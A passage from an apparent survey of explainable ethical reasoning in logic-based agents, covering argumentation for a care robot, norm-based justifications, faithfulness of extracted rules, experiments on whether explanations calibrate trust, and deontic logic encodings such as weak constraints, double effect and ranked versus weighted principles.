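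Removing irrelevant details from ethical explanations is risky, because what counts as irrelevant depends on the set of cases. If everyone in the designer's cases had consented, consent would make no difference to any of the cases, and the method could drop it from the explanation.

### Arguments that survive attack

Duties often conflict, and a proof that an action is permitted does not show how the agent weighed one duty against another. Formal argumentation represents such conflicts directly. In the assumption-based version, an argument is a deduction from rules and assumptions, and each assumption has a contrary. One argument attacks another if it proves the contrary of an assumption the other uses. A set of arguments is acceptable if no member attacks another member and the set attacks every outside argument that attacks it.

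Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, apply this to a robot that cares for an elderly person. The Value Driven Agent scores each possible action by how far it satisfies or violates seven duties, and ranks the actions using a principle learned from ethicists' judgments. In their main example, the robot has reminded a patient to take medication, the patient has refused, and the battery is full. Four actions satisfy at least one duty:

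| Action | Stay ready | Minimise harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the battery | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn the patient that it will notify an overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Go back to waiting for tasks | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The other three duties are zero for all four actions. The argument for each action assumes that its consequences are acceptable. An attacking argument uses a clause of the principle to show that those consequences are unacceptable, given what another action would achieve.

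Under one clause, an action is preferable to another if it is at least one degree better at minimising harm and not too much worse on certain other duties. Warning is two degrees better than charging at minimising harm and meets the other limits, which produces an attack on charging. Charging also faces attacks based on notifying and on waiting, but warning defeats both of those actions. Nothing attacks the argument for warning, so it survives.

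The robot can therefore explain a rejected action by naming the action that defeated it, the duties involved and the clause that ranked them. For example, it rejected charging its battery because warning the patient would do more to prevent harm, which under this clause outweighs both the robot's readiness and the patient's autonomy. For the chosen action, the robot can explain only that no attack on that action succeeded. Reminding the patient again satisfies no duty in this situation, so the robot never builds an argument for it, and the explanation for not doing it has to come from the scores.

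The explanation for charging shows an inspector that the clause that defeated it sets no effective limit on how much worse the preferred action may be for autonomy. An inspector who disagrees with that knows which clause to question. The explanation does not show where the clause came from, because Liao and colleagues left the link back to the ethicists' cases for future work. It also does not explain the duty scores, which come from a separate decision tree learned from an ethicist's examples.

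Arguments can also concern what the agent believes. In a second example, the robot's sensors report that its battery is both low and full. The robot has a rule that a full battery is not low, but the rule applies only to normal batteries, and the robot also has a report that its battery is abnormal. The argument for a low battery survives, so the robot can explain which of the two readings it accepted.

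Some dilemmas have no single best action. In *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025) treat ethical principles as assumptions that can attack one another through what they prescribe. Several sets of arguments may survive, each representing one side of the dilemma, so the system "disentangles, rather than solve[s]" the conflict. They put weights on the facts of the case but not on the principles, and let the user decide how strong a violation to accept.

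### Citing the rule an alternative would have broken

Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, justify whole courses of action. Their robot goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one. It could also walk out without paying. Its two temporal-logic rules are:

```
always:     not (leave and holding(o) and not bought(o))    higher priority
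eventually: leave and holding(o)                            lower priority
```

Here `o` stands for any item in the shop, and each item for which a rule fails counts as one violation. No amount of success on the lower rule can make up for a violation of the higher one:

| Course of action | Items stolen | Items left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and leave | 0 | 1 |
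| Take both, pay for the watch and leave | 1 | 0 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |

The robot buys the glasses and leaves the watch behind. When someone asks why the robot did something, the program first checks that it did. If someone asks why it didn't buy anything, the robot replies that it bought the glasses. Next, the program checks whether the robot could have acted otherwise. The robot could not have bought both items, so it says that this was impossible. If there was an alternative, the program constructs one and compares the rules that each course of action would break. If someone asks why the robot did not leave with everything, it replies that it could have, but only by breaking a more important rule. If pressed, the robot describes the theft and says that this would be worse than leaving the watch behind.

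When asked why it bought the glasses, the robot replies that it could have avoided buying them without breaking a more important rule, and gives buying the watch as an example. This answer is accurate because the rules give no reason to choose the glasses over the watch. The valuings in Winikoff's goal-plan-tree method are less accurate here, since the method would infer from the purchase that the robot preferred the glasses.

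Kasenberg and colleagues also translate the logic into natural English. The 89 people who rated the dialogues found them easier to understand than versions that put the formulas almost directly into sentences.

These answers justify the robot's conduct under its rules, but not the ranking of those rules. Stealing is worse than leaving the watch because someone gave the rule against stealing a higher priority. A more serious limitation is that the method assumes the robot has already found the best course of action. If a planning error had led the robot to steal, the method would have no answer designed for explaining that it should have acted differently. The method also assumes that every action has a predictable result, which is rarely true in real shops.

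### When the account is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it gives the reasons that actually produced the action. The simplest case is an agent that runs the same program that generates the explanation. If Tom's robot acts only on permissions it has proved, deleting the record of his consent would stop it from changing the dressing. xclingo rebuilds its derivations after the solver has finished, so they may not follow the solver's search, but they use the same rules and support the same conclusions.

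The wording can still be wrong. xclingo prints whatever sentence the programmer attached to a rule, and the solver ignores those sentences. If someone had labelled the permission rule "Tom's doctor has approved this", the robot would give that as its reason.

The Value Driven Agent is a less direct case, because Liao and colleagues added the arguments to an agent that already worked. But they built the arguments from the scores and clauses that the agent uses to rank its actions, and they proved that an action's argument belongs to at least one acceptable set exactly when the agent could rank that action first.

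It is harder to be confident when a neural network controls the robot and engineers extract rules from it afterwards. They usually measure how well the rules match the network by *fidelity*, which *ReShap* (2026) defines as the share of states in which both choose the same action. In *ReasonX* (2026), a small decision tree had a fidelity of 0.921 to a learned classifier, so the two disagreed on roughly one prediction in thirteen. A deeper tree would match better but give more complicated explanations. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a stricter standard, under which the simpler model must agree with the original on every possible input, but this can be very hard to compute.

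Average accuracy can also hide errors in the cases that matter most. A care robot spends most of its day doing harmless things, so extracted rules could match its behaviour in 99 percent of states and still be wrong in every state where the robot ignores a refusal.

Even if the extracted rules and the network agreed on every action, that would not show that they had the same reasons. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) makes a similar point about neural networks that write out their reasoning before moving a robot. For the strongest kind of faithfulness, the written reasoning must be a cause of the action, which is tested by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the action changes. If a network controlled Tom's robot, engineers could test it by removing the evidence of his consent. The extracted rules would then forbid changing the dressing, but the network might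 still change it.

*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows that matching a trained network closely can take many rules. Its method turns the network's decisions into an ordered list of Prolog rules. On a grid world with a key and a door, nine rules were enough, and they also worked on larger and smaller grids. But when the network acts on continuous measurements, the number of rules needed can grow exponentially with the number of measurements. With four measurements, doubling the resolution roughly halves the bound on disagreement between the rules and the network, but can require about eight times as many rules.

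Garrido-Merchán's method can also edit the rules, keeping only changes that improve performance. In a test where the network had limited training, the edited program outperformed the network in all fifteen runs. Such edits make the program a better controller but can make it a less accurate account of the network. Engineers can avoid this problem by running the program in place of the network, so that the proofs explain the program's own choices. They then have to accept the program's weaknesses. It performed worse than decision trees at balancing a pole on a cart.

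## Do explanations lead people to trust the agent appropriately?

Even when an explanation gives the agent's real reasons, a person still has to decide how much to rely on the agent. Trust is appropriate if it rises and falls with the agent's reliability. For example, a person trusts a robot too little if they double-check every tablet it brings even though it never makes mistakes, and too much if they swallow whatever it brings when it is error-prone. Winikoff and colleagues motivate their work on BDI explanations by arguing that explaining its behaviour is a crucial way for a system to earn an appropriate level of trust.

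Testing that argument requires at least two agents, one reliable and one unreliable. Suppose people rate their trust from 1 to 7, and without explanations they give the reliable agent 5 and the unreliable one 4. If explanations change the ratings to 6 and 3, people have become better at telling the agents apart. If the ratings change to 6 and 5, people trust both agents more, but the gap is no wider. An experiment with only the reliable agent would show the same one-point rise in both cases.

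Researchers often count any rise in trust as a success. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) concerns how people diagnose a learned agent's failures, and one of its hypotheses is that explanations will raise their trust in the agent.

### Ratings and rankings

Most evaluations of BDI explanations have measured whether people like them. In 2010, Broekens and colleagues asked 30 people to rate the usefulness and naturalness of explanations for eleven actions by their pancake-making agent. The explanations followed three patterns, and ten people rated each pattern. Explanations that cited the nearest goal scored slightly higher on average, but the best pattern depended on the action. Participants also built their own explanations from the agent's tree, and these suggested that the explanation for every action needed at least one element besides the goal.

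Winikoff and Sidorenko asked people to imagine a phone assistant called SAM that buys a bus ticket for someone who usually walks or cycles home. Participants ranked five explanations of the purchase. When an explanation included a valuing, such as a preference for the fastest way home, the odds that people would prefer it were about eleven times as high. Beliefs and desires roughly doubled the odds, while preparation ("I needed to buy a ticket so that you could go by bus") cut them by more than two thirds. Harbers and colleagues had earlier found that people rarely chose explanations based on preparation.

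The popularity of valuings is a little worrying, because Winikoff's 2026 method only infers them from the agent's choice.

Winikoff and Sidorenko also asked whether participants trusted SAM *because* it could give a relevant explanation. The wording is awkward for anyone who trusted SAM for another reason. Every participant also saw explanations, so the answers can't show whether participants would have trusted SAM less without them.

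In a larger 2024 survey, *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, Kopecka, Such and Luck asked 468 people to rate the usefulness of explanations for 28 actions by a household robot. Each explanation cited a belief, a goal or both, or just restated the action. People found explanations that cited both most useful. Those with a more positive attitude towards the robot gave higher ratings to every kind of explanation. The researchers measured attitudes after participants had read the explanations, so attitudes could have influenced the ratings or the other way round.

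Such ratings are weak evidence about whether an explanation helps people rely on an agent sensibly. Sado and colleagues cite work by Hase and Bansal, who tested whether explanations helped people predict what a system would do. People's ratings of an explanation did not match how much it helped. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in research on robots that model what people believe. People regard these robots as more trustworthy, but robots' explanations sometimes fail to improve people's understanding or decisions.

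One early experiment did measure behaviour. In *Evaluating Cognitive and Affective Intelligent Agent Explanations in a Long-Term Health-Support Application*, Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2019) studied children aged 6 to 14 with type 1 diabetes, who used a virtual robot for about three months. The children alternated between explanations based on beliefs and goals, explanations based on emotions, and no explanations. The researchers were surprised to find that children followed the robot's suggestions, such as playing a quiz or watching a video about diabetes, more often when it gave no explanation.

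This result doesn't necessarily mean the explanations reduced trust. A child who is told that the robot wants her to practise for her own good may believe it completely and still not feel like doing a quiz.

### Trust with and without an explanation

Winikoff ran a more direct test in the 2026 study, with a pancake-making robot and an unmanned search-and-rescue aircraft. Winikoff excluded 30 of the 161 responses because the participants failed at least one attention check, and another 27 because their answers to two sets of trust questions disagreed. That left 104 people in three groups of about 35. One group received full explanations, one received contrastive explanations, and one received none.

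Participants read three short scenarios about each system, describing the situation and what the system did. After each scenario they rated their trust and answered whether the system had done what it should. After the third, they filled in a longer trust questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5. The median scores were:

| Group | Pancake robot | Rescue aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanation | 3.5 | 3.67 |
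| No explanation | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full explanation | 3.0 (or 3.17) | 3.17 (or 3.0) |

The last row gives alternatives because Winikoff reports the two medians in one passage and swaps them in another. The order of the groups is the same either way.

Contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones for both systems, but neither kind differed significantly from no explanation. The experiment is therefore evidence about which kind of explanation to give, but it offers little support for the idea that giving one raises trust.

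Full explanations even seem to have done harm in two scenarios, one where the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula and one where the aircraft flew towards a charging station because its battery was low. In both, people who read the full explanation were less likely to believe that the system had acted correctly than people who read no explanation.

At the end of the survey, all participants saw both kinds of explanation for each scenario and chose between them. They preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two others (the pancake flip and the low battery), with no clear preference in the rest. So in the latter two, people chose the longer kind of explanation, which had left other participants less confident in the system than no explanation did.

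The evidence that contrastive explanations improved understanding is weak. Their readers reported understanding the system better than readers of full explanations in only one of the six scenarios. Six independent tests at the usual significance threshold would produce at least one such result by chance about a quarter of the time. The two groups also didn't differ in how they rated the explanations' quality and level of detail.

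Trust in technology as a whole also correlated with trust in the pancake robot (0.52) and, more weakly, in the aircraft (0.38).

### Why might an explanation lower confidence?

Winikoff suspects that full explanations were too long or too complex. That would explain why contrastive explanations produced higher trust, but it explains the two harmful cases less well. The full explanation listed four reasons in both of those cases, but seven in the last two aircraft scenarios, where Winikoff found no significant drop in confidence. Winikoff and Sidorenko's participants didn't favour the shortest explanations either.

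Some explanations may also have answered the wrong question. The contrastive explanation for the pancake flip was that the robot had a spatula, which explains why it didn't toss the pancake in the air. Winikoff suggests that participants may never have considered tossing, and may have wanted to hear that the first side was ready. The low-battery scenario seems to have the same problem. Its contrastive explanation was that the aircraft flew towards the charging station, instead of charging, because it wasn't at the station yet. This is true, but it leaves out the low battery, which is the fact a puzzled observer would need.

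A badly chosen foil can explain why people preferred the full versions in these scenarios, but not why those versions lowered confidence, since they contain no foil.

A third possibility is that people dislike being told what they already know. Kaptein and colleagues speculated that this was why the children followed fewer suggestions. Winikoff's participants had just read that the pancake was ready and that the robot had a spatula, and the full explanation repeated both facts. Perhaps people who hear an elaborate defence of something obvious start to wonder whether it needed defending. But other scenarios also repeated known facts without a significant drop, so this can't fully account for the results.

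Some of the wording may also have sounded like a mistake. In the low-battery scenario, the aircraft had just accepted a request to guide a responder, yet it stated in its full explanation that it had received no new requests. A reader could easily conclude that it had forgotten the responder. But in the next two scenarios, the aircraft was delivering supplies and its full explanation cited a task to guide the responder, which is at least as odd, and confidence didn't fall significantly. With about 35 people in each group, some of the differences between scenarios may just be noise.

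Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) give some support to the idea that people dislike redundant explanations in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*. They showed 33 people from universities a picture of a kitchen and described a robot doing something unexpected there. In the paper's introductory example, a user asks the robot to load cups into the dishwasher, but it leaves the cups on the table and first goes to open the dishwasher. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3.

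Participants also rated six explanations of each action for usefulness, again from 1 to 5. The key facts behind the robot's decision scored highest, at 4.38. Adding a redundant action reduced this to 4.06, and a long list of the robot's beliefs scored 3.88. Giving only the high-level goal scored 1.59, barely better than restating the action. A person who has just asked for a clean kitchen learns nothing from hearing that the robot wants to clean it. This result need not conflict with Broekens and colleagues, whose participants slightly favoured goals, because that study used the goal directly above the action.

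Wang and colleagues did not measure trust, but they designed a robot that explains only surprising actions. It keeps a list of which actions people expect to follow which, explains any action that isn't on the list, and then adds it. This would spare users many tedious explanations, but a robot that kept making the same mistake would explain it only the first time, unless someone asked.

### When the agent is wrong

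The systems in all six of Winikoff's scenarios behaved sensibly, so, as Winikoff points out, the extra trust that contrastive explanations produced was deserved. But the result would be the same if short, confident answers made people trust any system more, good or bad. None of the BDI evaluations described above tested whether explanations help people notice when an agent is making mistakes.

In a related study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues, cited by Winikoff, contrastive explanations made people significantly better at assigning responsibility for a collision or near miss but did not improve understanding. Assigning responsibility is useful after an accident, but appropriate trust depends more on whether people can predict one.

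*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did include an unreliable system. Thirty people each judged four plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms, two from a conventional planning program and two from a language model. The conventional program's plans were always correct, but the researchers arranged for half of the language model's plans to be wrong. Explanations significantly improved the average number of the language model's two plans that participants judged correctly, from 1.52 to 1.76.

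However, Chen and colleagues wrote the explanations themselves, and each one stated whether the plan was right or wrong. The study therefore compared decisions that people made after being told the answer with decisions that the same people made without an explanation, before learning the outcome. Surprisingly, they still got about one decision in eight wrong after being told. An agent explaining a mistaken plan of its own would normally present it as correct, so its explanation would help people much less.

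In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people's trust followed how often the planner was right. After learning whether the plans were correct, participants rated their trust in the conventional planner at 6.27 out of 7 and in the language model at 3.85. The researchers had expected explanations to increase trust in the language model, but the explanations made no significant difference. The model was wrong half the time with or without them, so unchanged trust is arguably the appropriate response.

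When Chen and colleagues also let participants ask the language model to rewrite part of its plan, average trust rose to 4.45 and the average number of correct judgments fell to 1.38 out of two. Neither change was statistically significant, but together they are consistent with overtrust.

Experiments can also measure what people do about a robot's faults. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) used a robot arm that had only partly learned what people wanted, such as keeping a mug upright and away from a laptop. The arm asked people for corrective demonstrations with no context, after showing them its current behaviour, or after explaining which feature it was unsure about. It learns its goals from demonstrations and is not a logic-based agent, but the same design would suit one. The design tests whether an explanation leads people to correct the right thing, which a trust questionnaire doesn't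 measure.

For BDI agents, such a test could well count against contrastive explanations. Suppose Winikoff's pancake robot wrongly believes that the first side is ready. The full explanation includes this belief, so anyone who looks in the pan can see the mistake. The contrastive explanation is only that the robot has a spatula, which is true but doesn't reveal the mistake. A contrastive explanation from Tom's robot could hide a more serious error. If its designer makes "no record that Tom has taken his tablet" a condition of the goal that both plans serve, the answer to "why did you bring the tablet instead of reminding him?" will leave that condition out, and so give Tom's daughter, who gave him a tablet an hour ago, no reason to object.

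## How are ethical rules written so that an agent can reason with them?

The explanations Tom's robot gives are only as good as the rules it cites, and someone has to write those rules. The constraint that keeps the robot out of the bathroom is simple because it excludes every outcome in which the robot goes in while Tom is there. Most duties are more complicated because agents can break them, and breaking one duty often creates another, such as a duty to admit the breach or repair the damage.

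### Chisholm's puzzle

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) also counts "the least one can do" among its concerns. In the standard system, O stands for "it is obligatory that", and the other notions follow from it. Something is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory, and permitted if its opposite is not obligatory. Three principles govern O:

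```
If p is a logical truth, then O(p).
If O(if p then q) and O(p), then O(q).
If O(p), then not O(not p).
```

The last principle means that duties never conflict. The system deliberately omits the principle that whatever is obligatory happens, because people do not always meet their obligations. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who do not pay their parking fines.

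In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man called Jones, whose neighbours need help. Four sentences are true of him:

1. Jones ought to go and help.
2. It ought to be that, if Jones goes, he lets the neighbours know first.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to let them know he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

These seem perfectly consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. In symbols:

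```
1. O(go)
2. O(if go then tell)
3. if not go, then O(not tell)
4. not go
```

Lines 1 and 2 give O(tell), by the second principle of the logic. Lines 3 and 4 give O(not tell). Jones therefore ought to tell his neighbours and ought not to, which the third principle rules out.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* reviews the obvious repairs, and none works well. Giving up the principle that duties never conflict makes things worse, because in the remaining logic a single conflict makes everything obligatory. Rewriting line 2 as "if go, then O(tell)" removes the contradiction but makes that duty redundant, because it now follows from line 4 alone (an "if" statement with a false condition is automatically true). Rewriting line 3 as "O(if not go, then not tell)" makes that duty redundant too, because it then follows from line 1.

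The problem comes from the meaning of O in the logic. Roughly, something is obligatory if it holds in every ideal world. Jones goes in every ideal world, so those worlds don't show what he should do once he has decided to stay at home.

One repair, by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, distinguishes ideal obligations from actual ones. In the encyclopedia's version of the puzzle, someone breaks a promise to a friend. Their ideal obligation is to keep the promise and not apologise, but their actual obligation is to apologise. The encyclopedia's objection is that it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide action. A robot could act on the actual obligation and keep a record of the ideal one, so that it can report that it fell short.

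Other logicians distinguish the times at which duties apply, but Gupta and colleagues cite a version in which time plays no part. In this version, there ought to be no dog, and if there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign. However, there is a dog, and if there is a dog, there ought to be a sign.

### Duties that can lose

Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, write duties as defeasible rules, which other considerations can override. Unlike an ordinary constraint, a weak constraint, marked `:~`, lets the program break it at a cost. A simplified version for Jones is:

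```
:~ not go.          [1:3]
:~ go, not tell.    [1:2]
:~ not go, tell.    [1:2]
```

The brackets give the cost of a breach and its level of importance. The solver finds the answer sets with the lowest cost at the highest level, and uses lower levels only to break ties. Jones has four options:

| What Jones does | Cost at level 3 | Cost at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Goes and tells | 0 | 0 |
| Goes without telling | 0 | 1 |
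| Stays at home and does not tell | 1 | 0 |
| Stays at home but tells | 1 | 1 |

If Jones is free to choose, the best option is to go and tell. If he has already stayed at home, the options in the first two rows are no longer available, and the best remaining one is to say nothing. There is no longer a contradiction, and the cost at level 3 still shows that he did something wrong.

That last detail separates a breach from an exception. Hatschka and colleagues illustrate the difference with rules for holiday cottages. A cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. Cottages by the sea may have fences. A fence by the sea is therefore an exception and can be any colour. An inland fence is a breach even if it's white, though a white one is better than a green one.

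For the Jones example, Gupta and colleagues instead treat a duty as an ordinary constraint that the program drops once the agent has broken it. This also avoids the contradiction, but it treats a breach much like an exception. If Jones is free to choose, their program accepts two outcomes, one where he goes and tells and one where he does neither, and does not rank one above the other. That is good enough for checking what follows from a breach but not for deciding what to do, because an agent could escape a duty by ignoring it. A programmer can at least record a breach by naming it, as Gupta and colleagues do with `fail_to_return_car` in an example about a borrowed car.

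The choice also affects how the robot can explain its actions. Suppose Tom falls in the bathroom and calls for help. The designer could write this as an exception that lifts the ban on entering, or write a duty to help that outranks the ban. The robot goes in either way, but under the exception it has done nothing that needs excusing. If the duty outranks the ban, the robot has still intruded on Tom, and it can explain that it had a good reason.

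Hatschka and colleagues tested their rules on a version of the video game Pac-Man in which eating ghosts is wrong. A player that had learned the game chose its moves, and a logic program filtered out those that might break the rules. Over 1,000 games, the player ate about 0.03 ghosts per game, compared with about two for a player in an earlier experiment that gave the rule little importance. Some breaches were unavoidable, as when two vulnerable ghosts cornered the player. In a harder version, sparing the blue ghost took priority over sparing the orange one, and the player ate 0.002 blue ghosts and 0.043 orange ones per game.

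The program could not apply "do not eat the ghost" directly, so Hatschka and colleagues had to work out which moves might lead to eating a ghost and write rules against those moves.

### One case under several theories

A program can work out an action's consequences if it has a model of actions and their effects. *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) builds such a model in the event calculus, a logical notation for events and the facts they change. An event can make a fact true or false, and most facts then stay as they are until another event changes them. Some events are the agent's actions, and others happen automatically once their preconditions hold.

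They object to earlier programs in which the programmer labels an action as, say, an intentional killing, and a rule then forbids whatever has that label. The programmer has done the moral reasoning in such a case, and the program only looks up the answer. Their own framework divides the work between four models:

- The action model simulates what happens after each possible action.
- The causal model traces which events led to which.
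- The model of the Good assigns values to events, for example by counting a cure as good and a death as bad.
- The model of the Right determines which actions are permissible.

The Good and the Right can conflict. *Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a starving orphan who takes an apple from a supermarket. Stealing is bad, but taking the apple may still be acceptable.

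Because the models are separate, a designer can replace one and leave the others alone. Berreby and colleagues demonstrate this with a doctor who has three experimental treatments for a harrowing disease. For every 100 patients, the results are:

| Treatment | Recover | Die | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Gamma has a catch. Of the 50 patients who recover, 30 do so only because they receive organs from the 30 who died.

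In simplified form, three rules for the model of the Right are:

```
forbidden(A) :- causes(A, killing).
forbidden(A) :- total(A, N), total(B, M), N < M.
forbidden(A) :- causes(A, E1), bad(E1), causes(E1, E2), good(E2).
```

The top line is a ban on killing. The middle line is act utilitarianism, which forbids any action if another available action has better consequences overall. With one point for each recovery and minus one for each death, Alpha scores −5, Beta 5 and Gamma 20.

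The bottom line expresses the core of the doctrine of double effect, which Berreby and colleagues trace to Thomas Aquinas. The doctrine permits an act with both good and bad effects if the act is not bad in itself, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good is in proportion to the bad. The program has separate rules for acts that are bad in themselves and for acts that do more harm than good.

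The three theories give different verdicts and need different facts:

| Theory | Permits | Facts it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on killing | None of them | Whether the treatment causes a killing |
| Act utilitarianism | Gamma | The size of every good and bad effect, for every option |
| Double effect | Beta | Which effects cause which, what the agent intends, and the overall balance |

The doctrine of double effect excludes Alpha because it does more harm than good, and Gamma because the deaths supply the organs. In Beta, the treatment causes both the deaths and the recoveries, but neither causes the other. A program that recorded only the total deaths and recoveries could not distinguish Beta's deaths from Gamma's.

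Berreby and colleagues also apply five other principles. One permits only the option whose worst consequence is least bad, which is Alpha, with 20 deaths. So each treatment is the only permissible one under some principle that people have seriously defended.

Changing the model of the Good also changes the verdicts. When Berreby and colleagues replace the value of helpfulness with a right to life, every patient whose right the treatment respects counts as a good result, including those who don't get better. Alpha then scores 60, Beta 50 and Gamma 40. The same act utilitarian rule now permits only Alpha, the least deadly treatment, instead of the deadliest. Double effect permits both Alpha and Beta.

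### Causes and intentions

The doctrine of double effect appeals to programmers partly because ordinary people seem to follow it. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) cites a large study by Hauser and colleagues in which people's choices in moral dilemmas fitted the doctrine regardless of their ethical outlook. The paper concludes that the doctrine "in a sense rises above" disputes over which ethical theory is best.

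But coded versions of the doctrine differ on how the benefits must compare with the harm. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* requires the benefits to outweigh the harm by a significant amount, while Berreby and colleagues' program requires only that the harm not outweigh the benefits. Beta passes their test with 30 recoveries against 25 deaths, but it probably would not pass the stricter one.

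Intention is even harder to represent. Berreby and colleagues assume that anyone who uses an event as a means intends it, and acknowledge that their program handles intention only implicitly. The program would therefore give the same verdict on Beta if the doctor secretly wanted some of the patients dead. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a program in which the designer lists the intended consequences of each action. This makes intention explicit, but ties it to the kind of action rather than to the agent's reasons in a particular case. A BDI agent already records its goals, which might be a better source of information about its intentions.

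Dennis and Fisher's program ran a smart home and followed the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one. If a fire broke out at night, the home was supposed to turn on the lights and evacuate everyone. The designers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because it used energy, and with these values the program did not evacuate people.

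Under its test for causes, one thing causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. Without the lights, nobody could have seen their way out and reached safety, so the lights were a cause of people's safety. They also had a negative value, so they were a harm used as a means to a good. Double effect forbids this however small the harm and however large the good, so the total of +9 made no difference.

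The team that built the system could not agree on how to resolve this. Dennis and Fisher are now inclined to treat energy use as a separate consequence of having the lights on. People need light to escape, but using energy doesn't itself help them escape, so the bad effect would no longer be a means to anything. That seems right, but it also means that whether the home saves its occupants depends on which item in a list is assigned the value −1.

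### Ranked and weighted principles

Sometimes every available plan breaks some principle. Dennis and Fisher describe an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. Its designers gave it four principles, in order of importance:

1. Do not harm people.
2. Do not harm animals.
3. Do not damage the aircraft.
4. Do not damage property.

The aircraft favours plans that break the fewest and least serious of these rules. If it can reach an empty field, it lands there. If its only options are an empty public road and a field with people in it, it chooses the road, because damaging the road is less serious than hurting someone.

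Another way of choosing is to give each principle a weight and add up the weights of those that a plan would break. The two methods can disagree. Suppose the aircraft can land in a meadow, where it would hit a sheep, or in a yard, where it would damage itself and a shed. Let animals have a weight of 3, and the aircraft and property 2 each:

| Landing site | Most serious principle broken | Sum of weights |
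|---|---|---|
| Meadow | Harm to animals (rank 2) | 3 |
| Yard | Damage to the aircraft (rank 3) | 2 + 2 = 4 |

The agent sends the aircraft to the meadow if it uses the weighted sum, but to the yard if it uses a strict ranking, because under that ranking no amount of damage to things can outweigh harm to an animal.

The two methods would always agree with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, provided each principle counts only once per plan, because each weight is greater than all the lower ones combined. If the aircraft could damage ten sheds, and each counted separately, their total of 10 would exceed the 8 for harming a person. The designer could raise the weights again, but no fixed set of weights will always match the ranking unless there is a limit to how many breaches a plan can involve.

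The better method depends on what the principles protect. Adding up costs could lead an aircraft to hit someone to save enough sheds, which few people would want. A strict ranking would have it destroy a whole street of empty houses to spare one sheep. Weak constraints can combine the two methods, because levels are strictly ranked and costs within a level add up. Hatschka and colleagues show how to make one duty exactly as important as three others together, by putting all four at the same level and giving the first a cost of 3 and the others a cost of 1 each.

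### Weighing facts and risks

Baldi and colleagues give weights to the facts of a case instead of to principles. In their example, a seriously ill patient refuses medication. The risk to the patient's health is rated 7 out of 10, and the strength of the refusal 9. The argument for giving the medicine depends on the risk and the argument for withholding it depends on the refusal, so each takes the weight of that fact. The program therefore slightly favours withholding the medicine.

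If the user lets the program ignore conflicts with a strength of up to 7, the program can accept both respect for the patient's autonomy and concern for the patient's good. But it then supports both giving the medicine and withholding it, so a person still has to choose.

Baldi and colleagues don't rank the principles in advance, but their method is not fully neutral between them. Comparing a health risk scored 7 with a patient's refusal scored 9 assumes that a point on one scale counts as much as a point on the other, so whoever sets the scales decides how much weight the patient's wishes get relative to their health.

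In *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, Dyoub and Lisi (2025) base decisions on the risk of harm. They use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. Their care robot also faces a patient who refuses medicine. It uses the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition to estimate the risk of physical harm. It accepts the refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if the risk is medium, and tries again at once if the risk is high.

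Each rule has a certainty factor, which expresses how strongly the experts believe it. To apply a rule, the program multiplies the degree of truth of its least true condition by the certainty factor. Suppose the rule "if the illness is severe and the patient's mental condition is bad, then the risk is high" has a certainty factor of 0.9. If the first condition is true to degree 0.9 and the second to degree 0.8, then "the risk is high" is true to degree 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

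Dyoub and Lisi checked their rules against a reference model they had discussed with medical experts. The experts expected a figure above 0.7 in this case, so the program passed. The comparison also showed that the rules left out the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. Even after Dyoub and Lisi added these, a second test case scored 0.64 where the experts expected more than 0.7, so the rules still needed correcting.

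Fuzzy rules suit words like "severe", which have no sharp boundary, although someone still has to decide how severe each condition is. They also make small differences between designers' choices easy to miss. Baldi and colleagues' patient is much like Dyoub and Lisi's, with a severe illness and reduced mental capacity. Baldi and colleagues' program leans towards withholding the medicine because it counts the strength of the patient's refusal. Dyoub and Lisi's program would have the robot try again at once because its rules consider only physical harm. These responses favour different outcomes, but they are not strict opposites, since a robot can ask twice and still accept a refusal.

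### Whose ethics?

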